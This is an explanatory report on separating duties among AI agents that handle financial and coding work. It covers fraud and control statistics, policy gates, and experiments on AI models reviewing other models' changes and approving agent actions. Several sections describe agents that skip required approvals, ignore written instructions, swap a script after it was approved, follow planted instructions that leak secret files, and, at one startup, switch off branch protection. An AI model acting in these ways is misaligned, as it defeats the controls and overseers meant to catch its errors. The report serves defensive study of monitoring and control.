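That other control is a compensating control, and the auditor can accept it if it is precise enough to prevent or detect a material misstatement. Suppose a lender earns $40 million a year in late fees, treats a $5 million error as material, and lets agents change the fee calculation without human review. If an employee recalculates a well-chosen sample of fees from the loan contracts every month, that might be an acceptable compensating control, because it could catch an error well below $5 million.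 It would not be enough for a manager to investigate only when monthly fee income moves by more than $1 million, because that check could miss an error of $900,000 a month, which comes to $10.8 million over a year.

Under the PCAOB standard, small companies that cannot separate every duty may use alternative controls, and the auditor should evaluate whether those controls work. A company with many agents and few employees might argue for similar treatment, but it would still need a check that meets the same standard of precision.

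### The record of fraud among people

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) surveys its members about fraud by people against their own employers. Its report *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories. One person acted alone in 51% of the cases, with a median loss of $55,000. Two people took part in 18%, with a median loss of $125,000, and three or more in 31%, with a median loss of $324,000.

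ACFE suggests that collusion leads to greater losses partly because conspirators can get past controls that stop a single employee. But large schemes may also need or attract more people, and the survey cannot separate these explanations. Some schemes involved vendors and others involved customers, and median losses in both groups were higher than when employees colluded with each other. Dividing duties among staff does not remove the risk that one of them will work with an outsider.

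Examiners named the override of existing controls as the main weakness in 19% of cases, and a lack of controls in 33%. Owners and executives caused a median loss of $475,000, against $50,000 for ordinary employees. Senior people can overrule others more easily, but override was the main weakness in about a fifth of cases at every level of seniority, so their higher losses must have other causes too.

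ACFE also compared losses at organisations with and without each of 18 controls, but separation of duties was not one of them. The closest controls it covered also have a second person look at the work. Organisations with management review had a median loss of $84,000, against $186,000 for those without it. Job rotation and mandatory holidays give a replacement the chance to notice a fraud, and organisations that used them had a median loss of $65,000, against $128,000 for those that did not. These differences may partly reflect better management in general.

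The larger problem is that the survey includes only discovered frauds. If separation of duties stops or deters a clerk from inventing a supplier, no case enters the data, so a successful control can look weak. Suppose employees attempt 100 frauds alone and 20 in pairs, and separation of duties stops 80 of the solo attempts but none of the paired ones. Collusion then accounts for half of the 40 frauds that succeed, although the control stopped two-thirds of all attempts. So although 49% of ACFE's cases involved collusion, we cannot tell from that figure how often separation of duties fails.

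The sample is also limited because each examiner described only the largest case they had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025, and only if the investigation was complete and they were reasonably sure who was responsible. The typical fraud is probably smaller than these figures suggest, and the most successful frauds may be missing.

These figures also come from a setting where people could notice and report each other's fraud. Tips exposed 43% of the frauds in the survey, and more than half of the tips came from employees. If agents handle a process from start to finish, fewer employees see each transaction and can report fraud. The survey contains no evidence on whether agents would report each other.

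### Segregation of duties in reported material weaknesses

Companies' own disclosures also show problems with separating duties. Moss Adams' *Trends in Public Company Material Weaknesses* (2025), an accounting firm's analysis of US filings, lists poor segregation of duties as a recurring cause of material weaknesses and links it to insufficient staffing and expertise. Over 60% of adverse reports came from companies that had filed one before. KPMG (2024) also links staff shortages to difficulty separating duties within IT systems, which can let management bypass those systems' built-in controls.

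It is hard to give a single percentage for how often inadequate segregation of duties appears in reports of material weaknesses. A KPMG study of 1,176 such reports from 2021 to 2025 found that the weaknesses often had several overlapping causes, and the same company could appear in more than one year. A small company might report too few accountants, poor access controls and inadequate segregation of duties, all because one person does three jobs, so a tally of causes would count the same problem three times.

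Deloitte reports that 61% of companies disclosing material weaknesses over a 12-month period had weaknesses with a technology component, and singles out failures in access and change management. It also found that 98% of the weaknesses had a documentation component, such as insufficient evidence that someone had carried out a control. Agents could fix many of these documentation gaps quickly, since they can attach a ticket, an approval and test results to every change. The number of reported weaknesses might then fall even if the approvals stopped no more bad changes than before.

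Like the fraud survey, these disclosures cover only detected problems, in this case weaknesses that management or the auditor found. They also provide little evidence of actual harm, because a material weakness requires only a reasonable possibility of misstatement.

### The accounting firms on agent workflows

The large accounting firms now warn that agents can defeat separation of duties even when each agent has limited permissions. KPMG warns that workflows in which a central agent assigns tasks to others can combine traditionally separate roles into one process, and it considers the risk greater when the agents share a model. It also warns that shared service accounts weaken the audit trail, because several agents act under one name.

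Some conflicts appear only when someone looks across several systems. Acciarri and Sullivan (2026), who both work at the accounting firm PwC, describe an unnamed technology company in *Where agentic AI breaks enterprise controls and how to close the gap*. When a sales agent closes a deal, a second agent records the revenue, a third buys outside services and a fourth updates sales commissions. Each agent works in its own system and has no conflicting permissions there, so every access review passes.

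The agents recorded revenue before the cost of the outside services was fully known, and commissions rose on the same deals. Nobody reviewed the economics of the whole transaction. After nine months, an internal audit found 87 cases in which the commission exceeded the profit left after outside costs. The example may be illustrative, so it is better evidence of how such a conflict can arise than of how often it does. Such a conflict can arise without any agent misbehaving or making a mistake in its own task.

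Acciarri and Sullivan recommend testing separation of duties over the whole chain of transactions, using shared identifiers so that an auditor can trace each transaction between systems. They also recommend including the software that coordinates the agents in SOX audits. BDO's *Modernizing Segregation of Duties*, which does not focus on AI, similarly warns that someone who can change approval paths, adjust tolerance settings or build bots may create the same weakness as someone with conflicting permissions. An access review that lists only who can approve payments would miss an agent that can change which payments need approval.

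Companies often rely on a software vendor's SOC 1 report, an audit report on the vendor's controls relevant to its customers' financial reporting. KPMG cautions that standard reports may not address the risks of agents built into a vendor's product, so customers need to check whether the tested controls cover those risks.

The firms sell audit and advisory services in this area, and these papers give warnings and recommendations without measuring how common the conflicts are. Their advice on human approval also allows different designs. While KPMG recommends building human approval points into agent workflows, its *When AI moves from assistant to actor* (2026), written for company boards, describes a shift from approving each action beforehand to supervising agents and intervening when something falls outside set limits. It adds that management and the board remain responsible for what the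 agents do.

Supervision of that kind can satisfy an auditor, since the PCAOB standard recognises controls that detect errors as well as those that prevent them. It is a weaker safeguard for payments, because the money may be gone before anyone notices. In the ACFE survey, 56% of defrauded organisations recovered none of their losses.

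## Experiments on a gate that the agent cannot change

A policy gate is a program outside the model that allows or refuses each action by fixed rules. Unlike a written rule for the agent, it doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation. In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Qishuai Jing, an independent researcher, built a gate for agents that can run commands and change files, and measured how many harmful actions got past it.

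### One action through four roles

Jing's system has four roles. A planner drafts each action, a policy gate decides whether to allow it, an executor carries it out, and an auditor checks the records later.

Suppose an agent is trying to delete last year's late-fee reports. The planner saves a script that would delete them and submits a request to run it. The request can be an ordinary command, or a form with fixed fields for the type of operation, the full file path and other details. The gate can judge the form more easily because it doesn't have to interpret a command.

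The gate compares the request with a file of 17 rules, records the script's digest, and returns one of three verdicts: allow, deny or ask. "Ask" means that a person has to approve the action within a fixed time, or the request counts as denied. If a manager approves this request, the executor computes the script's digest again, confirms that it matches the approved one, and checks that the approval is unused. It then runs the script and marks the approval as spent. Each step goes into a log, which the auditor reads on a schedule to find anything unresolved.

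Jing assumes that the agent is hostile, or that an attacker controls it, and that it can submit any command. Jing also assumes that the agent has no write access to the gate, the rules or the log. This second assumption would have failed at Manji's startup, where the agents could switch off branch protection. Jing's results therefore apply only to companies that have already put the control where the agent cannot change it.

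### Telling a model to ask first

Jing separately tested the alternative of simply telling the model to seek approval. Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Astra all received the same instruction to get explicit approval before any dangerous action. Each model decided what to do in 150 cases, five times per case. Together they let through 78.1% of the openly dangerous operations and 94.7% of the attacks written to slip past a check. Repeated runs of the same case agreed only 48.7% to 71.3% of the time, depending on the model, even at the setting meant to minimise randomness.

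Jing counted a request for approval as permission, assuming that a single agent would grant its own request. The figures therefore do not show how often the models disobeyed, because a model that asks before a dangerous operation has followed the instruction. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on dangerous operations because it never refused anything, but it asked for approval in about a third of all its calls. The 78.1% is better read as the share of dangerous operations that would go ahead if nobody independent answered the requests, as when one agent holds every role.

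Other experiments give clearer evidence that instructions alone are a weak safeguard. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) tested an agent that had to summarise a document containing planted instructions to leak secret files. A prompt warning the agent against leaks failed in all five runs, while rules enforced outside the model prevented the leak every time.

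Another experiment tested an approval step in a drug-safety research system, where agents needed a supervisor's approval before querying a US database of drug labels. Without enforcement, the agents skipped this step in all 15 runs, making 40 unapproved queries in total. With enforcement, the gate blocked the unapproved queries, the agents then obtained approval and tried again, and they complied in all 15 runs. The answers were correct in every run of both versions. This shows that a gate can make agents ask for approval, but the experiment did not test whether the supervisor would have rejected a bad request.

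Coding agents often get their instructions from a file in the project. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria et al., 2026) checked 2,053 such instructions against the agents' later commits. The agents always followed 54.4% of them and never followed 37.3%. Agents at Manji's startup likewise ignored standing written corrections. Wording makes some difference. In *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?* (2026), Claude Opus 5 complied with 78.0% of direct instructions but only 64.2% of conditional ones. This is a problem for approval rules, many of which are conditional, such as "if the change affects payments, ask finance first". Qwen3-Coder-Next complied less than 1.5% of the time regardless of wording.

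### What each layer stopped

Jing tested the gate on 313 cases in five groups:

- 54 legitimate tasks
- 74 openly dangerous operations
- 122 disguised attacks
- 31 attempts to misuse an approval, for example by changing a file after someone had approved it
- 32 faults, such as a missing rules file or a log that the system could not write to

Jing set the cases, and the correct verdict for each, before testing any version of the system. Eight variants were then tested on them, from no gate to the complete system. The table shows the five variants that are easiest to compare. It leaves out five disguised attacks that could not have run on any system, and it again counts requests for approval as permission.

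| Variant | Disguised attacks that succeeded (of 117) | Approval misuse blocked | Legitimate tasks refused (of 54) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 98.3% | Not applicable | 0% |
| Gate that checks the text of commands | 43.6% | 2 of 27 cases | 0% |
| All four roles | 30.8% | 61.3% | 0% |
| The same, with a check of the file's exact bytes | 30.8% | 90.3% | 0% |
| The same, with a sandbox | 7.7% | 90.3% | 11.1% |

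Without a gate, 115 of the 117 attacks succeeded. The text rules stopped 64 of those, the rest of the four-role design stopped another 15, and the sandbox stopped 27 of the remaining 36. A sandbox is an operating-system boundary that limits what a program can read, write or reach. It blocks a forbidden write when a program attempts it, so it works without interpreting the request.

In *ActPlane*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap between checking requests and checking what programs do. They compared several enforcement methods on 190 agent runs, 114 of which broke a rule. Three methods that checked only prompts or tool requests detected 34% to 40% of the violations. Enforcement inside the operating system detected 77.2%, because it also monitored what programs did after starting. It wrongly intervened in 18 of the 76 runs that broke no rule, compared with 24 to 28 for the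 other three methods. Two quite different experiments therefore suggest that a gate that checks only the agent's requests will miss many violations.

The sandbox may matter more than Jing's table shows. For one comparison, Jing ran attacks with the sandbox switched off, and two of them reached the live installation and deleted a protected file. Jing restored the file and excluded those attacks from the rerun. The variants without a sandbox are supposed to have a gate that the agent cannot change, but on the computer Jing used, the sandbox provided at least part of that protection.

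The 7.7% figure also has weaknesses. It comes from a model of the sandbox's behavior, because Jing did not run every case on the complete system. In a partial rerun on the real sandbox, 5 of 66 attacks (7.6%) took effect. But these were not the five attacks that the model had predicted, and the model gave a rate of only 3.0% for the same 66 attacks. The close match between 7.7% and 7.6% is therefore partly luck. Three of the five successful attacks in the rerun deleted files inside the agent's own working area, and Jing could not interpret a fourth cleanly. The fifth deleted a file outside that area, which the sandbox should have prevented.

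The system did worse on openly dangerous operations than on disguised attacks. The complete version let through 23.0% of the dangerous operations, compared with 29.7% without the sandbox. Jing counted cases that the gate would have referred to a person as let through, so some of these may be referrals. If so, the system's safety depends heavily on who reviews them.

Jing also fixed faults that the cases exposed, then reported results on the same cases, so new attacks might succeed more often. Jing tested one Windows computer and left out collusion between agents, so a company that uses one agent to approve another's requests can't assume that the 7.7% applies to it.

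### Approval of exact bytes, usable once

In the first version of the system, an approval covered the request but not the contents of the file to be run. An agent could get approval for a harmless script, change the script and then run it. When Jing tried seven variants of this attack on a real system, two of them deleted a decoy file. Jing then tied each approval to the file's digest and had the executor check the digest just before running the file. After that, none of the seven ran. In the main benchmark, the share of approval misuse that the system blocked rose from 61.3% to 90.3%, while its results on disguised attacks did not change.

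Security researchers call this kind of flaw "time of check to time of use" because something changes between the check and the action. The problem is old in computing, but *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, found only two papers that focused on it for agents. GitHub's option to cancel an approval when new code arrives addresses the same problem for pull requests. *L3M* (2026), a newer agent system, also ties each approval to the exact bytes and prevents any party from both writing code and running it.

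The second feature is that each approval works only once. An earlier version blocked 77.8% of attempts to reuse an approval, and this rose to 100% once the executor recorded each approval as used. The flaw was easy to overlook because each reuse appeared in the log as an ordinary approval. Jing found it only by rerunning an action on a used approval.

However, single-use approvals are not enough if the system will issue a second one for the same decision. *Beyond Single-Use Tokens* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who approves a $500 transfer. The money goes out, but the confirmation gets lost, so the agent asks again. A system that tracks only used approvals treats this as a new request, issues a new approval and sends another $500.

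Xu and colleagues ran three families of models through 10,152 trials in which the result of an action was unclear. The agents repeated the request in 39.8% of all trials and in 58.0% of those where the confirmation had gone missing. An agent can do this without being hostile, since retrying after an error is normal behaviour.

Their solution records the user's decision itself, including the exact action and how many times it may happen. Any later request for the same action is checked against that record. This prevented every repeat in their tests and took about a millisecond per action. However, if the system crashes halfway through a payment and tries again, the bank or other service that receives the instruction still has to recognise the second attempt as the same payment.

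### What the gate costs

Jing's complete system refused 6 of the 54 legitimate tasks, or 11.1%. The first count was 11, but five of those tasks only read files, and the model of the sandbox had wrongly treated them as writing to files. With so few tasks, the true rate could plausibly be from 5% to 22%.

Jing traces all of these refusals to a mismatch between the gate and the sandbox, rather than to the gate's own rules. The gate allowed work in a temporary folder, but the sandbox did not let the agent write there. Users would find this confusing, because the system approves a task and then fails to carry it out. Making the two boundaries match should prevent many of these refusals, although widening the sandbox would also let a hostile agent do more.

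Relying on instructions alone caused fewer refusals. Claude Opus 5 failed to carry out 1 of 30 legitimate tasks, but it let through 53 of 59 disguised attacks, or 89.8%. The comparison with the gate's 7.7% is rough, because the models were tested on a sample of the cases with five attempts at each, while the gate checked every case in the full set once. But Jing drew the sample from the same benchmark, and these differences are unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

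The gate took about 4 to 6 milliseconds to reach a decision when the log was empty. Checking an approval meant searching the log, so decisions slowed as the log grew. A system making a few hundred decisions a day would reach 50,000 entries within a month or two, and at that size finding a recent approval took 164 milliseconds. After Jing changed the search to start from the newest entry, finding one took less than a millisecond. The gate uses no model calls, whereas asking the three models to decide cost an average of $0.22 per decision.

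A more serious problem was that the log lost records when several processes wrote to it at once. It recorded every step when one process was writing, but lost 9.66% of records with two processes and 31.32% with eight. The system gave no warning. A company with many agents would often have several writing at once, and an auditor sampling this log could not have selected the missing actions. Jing made each process wait its turn, which eliminated the losses in later tests but made each write about 4.5 times slower.

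A gate should also refuse actions when part of it breaks. Jing's did so in 87.5% of the fault cases.

### Whether other gates give similar results

Other researchers have tested similar gates, mostly against planted instructions (prompt injection). *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) checks each tool request against rules about which tools the agent may use and with what inputs. This cut the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, a public benchmark of office, banking and travel tasks, and from 70.3% to 3.9% on a second benchmark.

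*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) lets users write rules that stop an action or refer it to a person. The rules caught more than 90% of unsafe code runs and every hazardous action in a set of simulated household robot tasks. But the researchers wrote the rules from descriptions of the same risks they tested, and they reviewed the referred actions themselves. Their results, like Jing's, may therefore overstate protection against new risks.

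CaMeL instead splits the work between two models. One sees only the user's request and writes a fixed plan, while the other reads the untrusted documents but cannot use any sensitive tools. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) reports an attack success rate of 12.9% without CaMeL and 0.2% when each agent in a group used it.

All of these gates greatly reduced the number of harmful actions, but they differed much more in how much legitimate work they prevented.

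| Gate and test | Harmful actions that succeeded, without and with the gate | Legitimate tasks completed, without and with the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Jing, disguised attacks | 98.3%, 7.7% | 100%, 88.9% |
| Shi and colleagues, AgentDojo | 39.9%, 1.0% | Little change |
| Palumbo and colleagues, AgentDojo, rules about each action | 25.2%, 1.7% | 79.0%, 57.3% |
| Palumbo and colleagues, AgentDojo, stricter rules | 25.2%, 1.5% | 79.0%, 32.2% |
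| Wang and colleagues, robot tasks | 0% to 79% depending on the hazard, 0% | 58.6%, 54.3% |
| Peters-Gill and colleagues, CaMeL extended to groups of agents | 12.9%, 0.0% | Some loss, modest for the strongest models |

The attack rates cannot be compared between rows, because even the two teams that used AgentDojo started from different baselines. Palumbo and colleagues, however, tested two sets of rules on the same gate, which allows a direct comparison. The stricter set blocked any action with real consequences once the agent had read untrusted text, while the other checked whether the user had asked for that particular action. Both stopped almost the same share of attacks, but the stricter set prevented far more useful work. The amount of useful work lost can therefore depend more on the choice of rules than on the decision to have a gate.

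Enforcement can help an agent finish its work. Palumbo and colleagues also tested customer-service agents that had to follow an airline's or a shop's written policy. Enforcing the policy raised the share of airline tasks completed correctly from 74.7% to 81.5%, although one of the three models did slightly worse. When the gate blocked an action, the agent received the reason and could correct the action.

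That explanation seems to matter a lot. When Zheng and colleagues removed it and left only a generic refusal, the number of rule-breaking runs that ended correctly fell from 86 to 27 out of 114. In *AgentLTL* (2026), blocking an action with a warning improved compliance for five of seven models, while ending the run was the worst setting for four of them.

### Who controls the rules and their inputs

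Whoever writes a gate's rules takes over some of the approver's power. Writing the rules by hand is slow, so several teams had a model do it. In tests by Wang and colleagues, rules written by OpenAI's o1 model caught 87.26% of risky code and prevented traffic violations in five of eight driving scenarios. Rules adapted from earlier research prevented violations in all eight. Some of the model's rules covered only the examples it had seen, and others banned too much, such as pouring any liquid.

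Shi and colleagues let a model write the rules for each task and propose changes during the work. A separate program checks whether a change would give the agent more freedom. If it would, the change needs approval. Only 6% of changes needed this approval. This separates duties for the rules themselves, since the model can propose wider permissions but cannot grant them. However, the 1.0% attack rate comes from a test in which the system approved every such change automatically. When a person reviewed the initial rules and each proposed expansion, no attacks succeeded.

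A gate also relies on the information it receives. Xu and colleagues deliberately mislabelled tools that change data as tools that only read it, and 97.1% of 9,584 security test cases then ended in an unsafe action. An agent that can edit these labels has much the same power as one that can edit the rules, so a company has to protect the labels as well as the rules.

Groups of agents create another gap. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and still got it to send private data to an outsider. Text that the first two agents had treated as untrusted reached the third as an instruction from its user, a problem that checking each agent separately would not have revealed. They fixed it by keeping instructions and untrusted data in separate channels whenever agents communicate.

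Finally, a gate of this kind cannot apply many of the rules that software projects write for their agents. Zheng and colleagues examined 1,361 such rules from 64 projects. Only 45% concerned events that an operating system can detect, such as running a command or opening a file. Another 38% required reading a file's contents, and 17% concerned matters such as reasoning or style. Even the rules that software could check often depended on knowledge of the project, such as which command runs the full set of tests.

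For the late-fee fix, a gate could make sure the tests ran on the exact revision and that someone other than the proposer approved it. Palumbo and colleagues built a similar gate for a coding assistant, which could not publish its changes until security scans had covered every recent edit. But the gate would let through a wrong fee formula if the tests contained the same mistake, so a reviewer would still have to check the fees independently.

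## Experiments on AI models that review other models' work

A company that uses an AI model to review changes can reuse the session that wrote the change, start a new session of the same model, use a different model, or give the reviewer evidence that didn't come from the proposer. Researchers have tested all four, mostly with planted mistakes or programming puzzles. They studied mistakes and leniency rather than deliberate cooperation between agents, which could make a second review much less useful.

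### Asking the session that wrote the change

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) defined self-preference as a model's tendency to favour its own outputs over texts by other models or people. This isn't always a fault, since a model that writes better answers ought to prefer them. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) therefore counted self-preference as harmful only when the model favoured an answer that was objectively worse. Much of the self-preference in capable models was legitimate, but the harmful kind persisted, especially on tasks where the model's own answer was poor. Stronger models gave poor answers less often but showed more harmful bias when they did. This is a problem for an approver, because approval matters most when the proposer has made a mistake.

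In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested whether ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI rate the same action differently depending on where it appears in a conversation. In one test, a model wrote patches for real software issues, and the projects' own tests showed which patches worked. The model then rated each patch, either in a fresh conversation or in the one where it had written the patch.

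When a model rated patches in a fresh conversation, it rated the working patch above the faulty one in about 99% of comparisons. This fell to 92% when the model rated the patch in the turn after writing it, and to 89% when it wrote and rated the patch in a single response, mainly because it rated faulty patches higher. In another test, planted comments led models to write insecure code, and in one setting a model was five times as likely to approve such a patch when it judged its own work in the same conversation.

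Telling a model in a fresh conversation that it had written the patch typically changed the score by less than half a point out of ten. So moving the review to a new conversation avoids most of the problem, but telling a reviewer that a colleague wrote the code probably won't help much.

The bias is also easy to miss in testing. In the coding test, it disappeared when another model had written the patch, even with the same conversation format. A company that tested its reviewer on prepared examples could measure 99% but deploy a reviewer that achieves 89% on its own work. Extra reasoning did not consistently reduce the bias. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* found that long reasoning reduced harmful self-preference, but it studied a different bias, which occurs when a model chooses between answers. Khullar and colleagues used fairly simple tasks, so the size of the effect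 in long agent sessions is still unknown.

### The same model in a fresh session

A model that reviews its own change in a fresh session has no memory of writing it, but it has the same training. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, compared several kinds of same-model review on 30 items (code, technical documents and presentation scripts) containing 150 planted errors in total. The reviews were scored by F1, which combines the share of planted errors found with the share of reported errors that matched a planted one.

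A new session that received only the finished work scored 28.6%, and one that also received the original request scored 23.8%. A review in the original session scored 27.1%, and a second review there scored 21.7%. Only the second review scored significantly lower than the new session that received only the finished work.

This supports fresh sessions less strongly than the patch-rating experiment does. One possible reason is that separate sessions planted the errors, as Song explains in *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), so the original session was not judging its own mistakes. The records of the same-model reviews are also incomplete, and Song excluded one run because its origin was uncertain.

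In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 write programs for 116 medium and hard programming problems. Each model then reviewed its own programs and the other's. The reviewer received the problem and the draft but could not run code. It had to return a final program, which could be the draft unchanged.

| Writer | Reviewer | Programs passing before review | Programs passing after review | Failing programs fixed | Working programs broken |
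|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 83 | 98 | 21 | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 83 | 104 | 26 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 106 | 106 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 106 | 96 | 3 | 13 |

When reviewing its own code, GPT-5.5 fixed 21 of its 33 failing programs, so same-model review can help substantially. Claude fixed only three of its ten failing programs and broke three working ones. Xiang and colleagues suggest that Claude had already caught most of the mistakes a reviewer could find, since it took an average of 86 seconds per draft, compared with 39 for GPT-5.5. If so, same-model review will help less as models check their first drafts more carefully, because the remaining mistakes will mostly be ones the model can't detect.

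### A different model

Using a different model as the reviewer helped in only one direction. Claude fixed 26 of GPT-5.5's 33 failures, five more than GPT-5.5 fixed on its own. GPT-5.5 fixed three of Claude's ten failures, no more than Claude did, and broke 13 working programs. In one case it replaced a working method with a new one that failed.

An approver that can only accept or reject a change can't break working code in this way, though it can reject good code. The experiment also can't separate the effect of using a different model from the effect of using a better one, because Claude was better at these programming problems.

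Song measured the overlap between the errors that different reviewers found. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the material and planted 150 errors in it. In one run, a fresh Claude session found 56 of them and GPT-5.4 found 64. Both reviewers found 35 of the same errors, so together they missed 65.

These counts fit into the joint-miss formula. Claude missed 62.7% of the errors and GPT-5.4 missed 57.3%. If their misses were independent, both would have missed 35.9%, or about 54 errors. The observed 65 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.31:

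0.627 × 0.573 + 0.31 × √(0.627 × 0.373 × 0.573 × 0.427) ≈ 0.433

GPT-5.4 caught 29 (31%) of the 94 errors that Claude had missed, while a second fresh Claude session caught only 8 of the 94. Together, Claude and GPT-5.4 found 85 errors and the two Claude sessions found 64, a statistically significant difference.

However, on the 29 items where all the reviews succeeded, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of the 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that was not significant. Much of the gain may therefore come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer of this material.

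The measurements are also rough. Claude found 56, 37 and 29 errors in its three runs, so the result depends heavily on which runs are paired. The scoring program looked for keywords from Korean descriptions, but most of the Claude reviews in the main run were in English, so the program may have missed some of Claude's correct findings.

A reviewer can differ a lot from the proposer and still add little. Only 36.5% of the findings from Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, matched Claude's, compared with 52.2% between two Claude sessions. But Gemini found 20.0% of the planted errors in an average session, while Claude found 27.1%.

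### How often many models make the same mistake

Larger studies mostly measure how models answer questions rather than how they review work. They are still relevant because a reviewing model is likely to accept a wrong answer that it would have given itself. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) analysed the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random choice.

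Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even those from different companies. When one model graded the others, it overrated those less accurate than itself because it marked wrong answers as correct if it had made the same mistakes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) likewise found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. As models improve, correlated errors may therefore become a larger share of the errors that get past review, even while the total number of errors falls.

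Using models from different vendors lowers the correlation between models' errors only slightly. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) reports that, across 15 models on a mixture of general questions, the average error correlation was 0.53 between models from the same family and 0.46 between models from different families.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested how much reducing the correlation between models' errors lowers the chance that both accept a false claim. They had 15 openly available models judge whether claims were true, using a simple classifier to read each verdict from the model's internal activity. The error correlation was 0.36 within families and 0.26 across them. Yet pairs from the same family both accepted a given false claim 9.8% of the time, compared with 8.9% for pairs from different families.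 With a second type of classifier, the cross-family pairs did slightly worse.

The gain was small because, by the joint-miss formula, correlation accounted for only about half of the shared misses. The models' individual error rates would have produced the rest even if their errors were independent. A company choosing a reviewer should therefore measure how many of the proposer's faults each candidate catches, instead of assuming that another vendor's model will catch more.

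Adding more reviewers has limits too. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people counted as the correct answer. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.391. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes, where *k* is the number of judges and *r* is the average correlation:

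*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

The judges' majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. When all nine judges agreed, they were still wrong on about 9% of items.

If each of nine reviewers can veto a change, instead of the group voting on it, a fault gets through only when all nine miss it. Each of Kohli's nine judges was wrong on at least 280 of 1,000 items, but all nine were wrong together on only 51. Vetoes would therefore stop many more faults than a vote, and would also block more good changes.

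Some faults would still get through. Chen gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers, and all 67 failed on the same 17 problems. Every model tested also failed on the same 7.9% of programming tasks. A model can sometimes spot an error in a solution to a problem it couldn't solve, so these figures are only a rough guide to what reviewers would miss.

### A reviewer with different evidence

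Most experiments so far gave the reviewer little beyond the finished work. There is less evidence on reviewers that can check a change independently, but it is encouraging. OpenAI trained a dedicated code reviewer and found that access to the whole repository and the ability to run code both raised the share of real problems it found and the share of its reports that were correct. OpenAI then accepted a slightly lower detection rate in exchange for fewer false alarms, because developers stop using a reviewer that raises too many.

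The evidence is less clear on whether a reviewer should see the original request given to the proposer. When Song withheld it, F1 rose by 3.0 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.2 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and fell by 0.2 for GPT-5.4. Song did not test these differences for significance, and the result for Flash depends on how failed sessions are counted.

The case for withholding the proposer's explanations is stronger, because the proposer controls them more fully than any other evidence. Anthropic tested withholding them while building an automatic approver for its coding agent, Claude Code.

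### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI and Anthropic have both released approvers that decide whether a coding agent may take a particular action. Neither checks the agent's ordinary edits to project files.

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works inside a sandbox and must ask before doing anything outside it. When Auto-review is on, the request goes to a separate reviewing agent instead of the user. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* explains that the reviewer receives the planned action and recent context. It can approve low-risk actions, and high-risk ones if the user has authorised them clearly enough. If it denies a request, it gives a reason, and Codex must find a safer method or ask the user. OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the sandbox's boundaries do not change.

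*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) explains that the agent doing the task is under pressure to treat an approval as one more obstacle, while a separate reviewer only has to decide whether the action should go ahead. The paper illustrates the result with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval. Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720 and denied 7. After four of the denials Codex continued by a safer route, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user, so a person had to respond three times instead of 720.

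### What a 99% approval rate leaves open

An approval rate of 713 out of 720, or 99%, can come from a good reviewer or a useless one. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests and 10 of them are harmful. A good reviewer might deny nine of the harmful requests and one harmless one, for an approval rate of 99%. A reviewer that denied ten requests at random would have the same approval rate but would usually catch none of the harmful ones.

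Two error rates distinguish these reviewers. The miss rate is the share of harmful requests that the reviewer approves, and the false-denial rate is the share of harmless requests that it denies. If *b* is the share of requests that are harmful, *m* the miss rate and *f* the false-denial rate, then:

approval rate = *bm* + (1 − *b*)(1 − *f*)

The good reviewer has a miss rate (*m*) of 10% and a false-denial rate (*f*) of about 0.1%. The random reviewer's rates are about 99% and 1%. When harmful requests are rare, the approval rate depends almost entirely on *f* and gives very little information about *m*.

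Trębacz and colleagues estimated how often Auto-review wrongly denies requests and how often it misses harmful actions. It approved 99.1% of a sample of real requests that users had approved. This suggests a false-denial rate of at most about 0.9%, since users may have approved some requests that deserved denial. On artificial test cases, it missed 9.7% of actions in which an overeager agent went too far, such as deleting data irreversibly. It missed 0.7% of attacks that used planted instructions to run code, steal secrets or upload data. It missed 9.8% when other kinds of attack, such as destructive deletion, were included, although the team considered most of the extra misses too minor to block.

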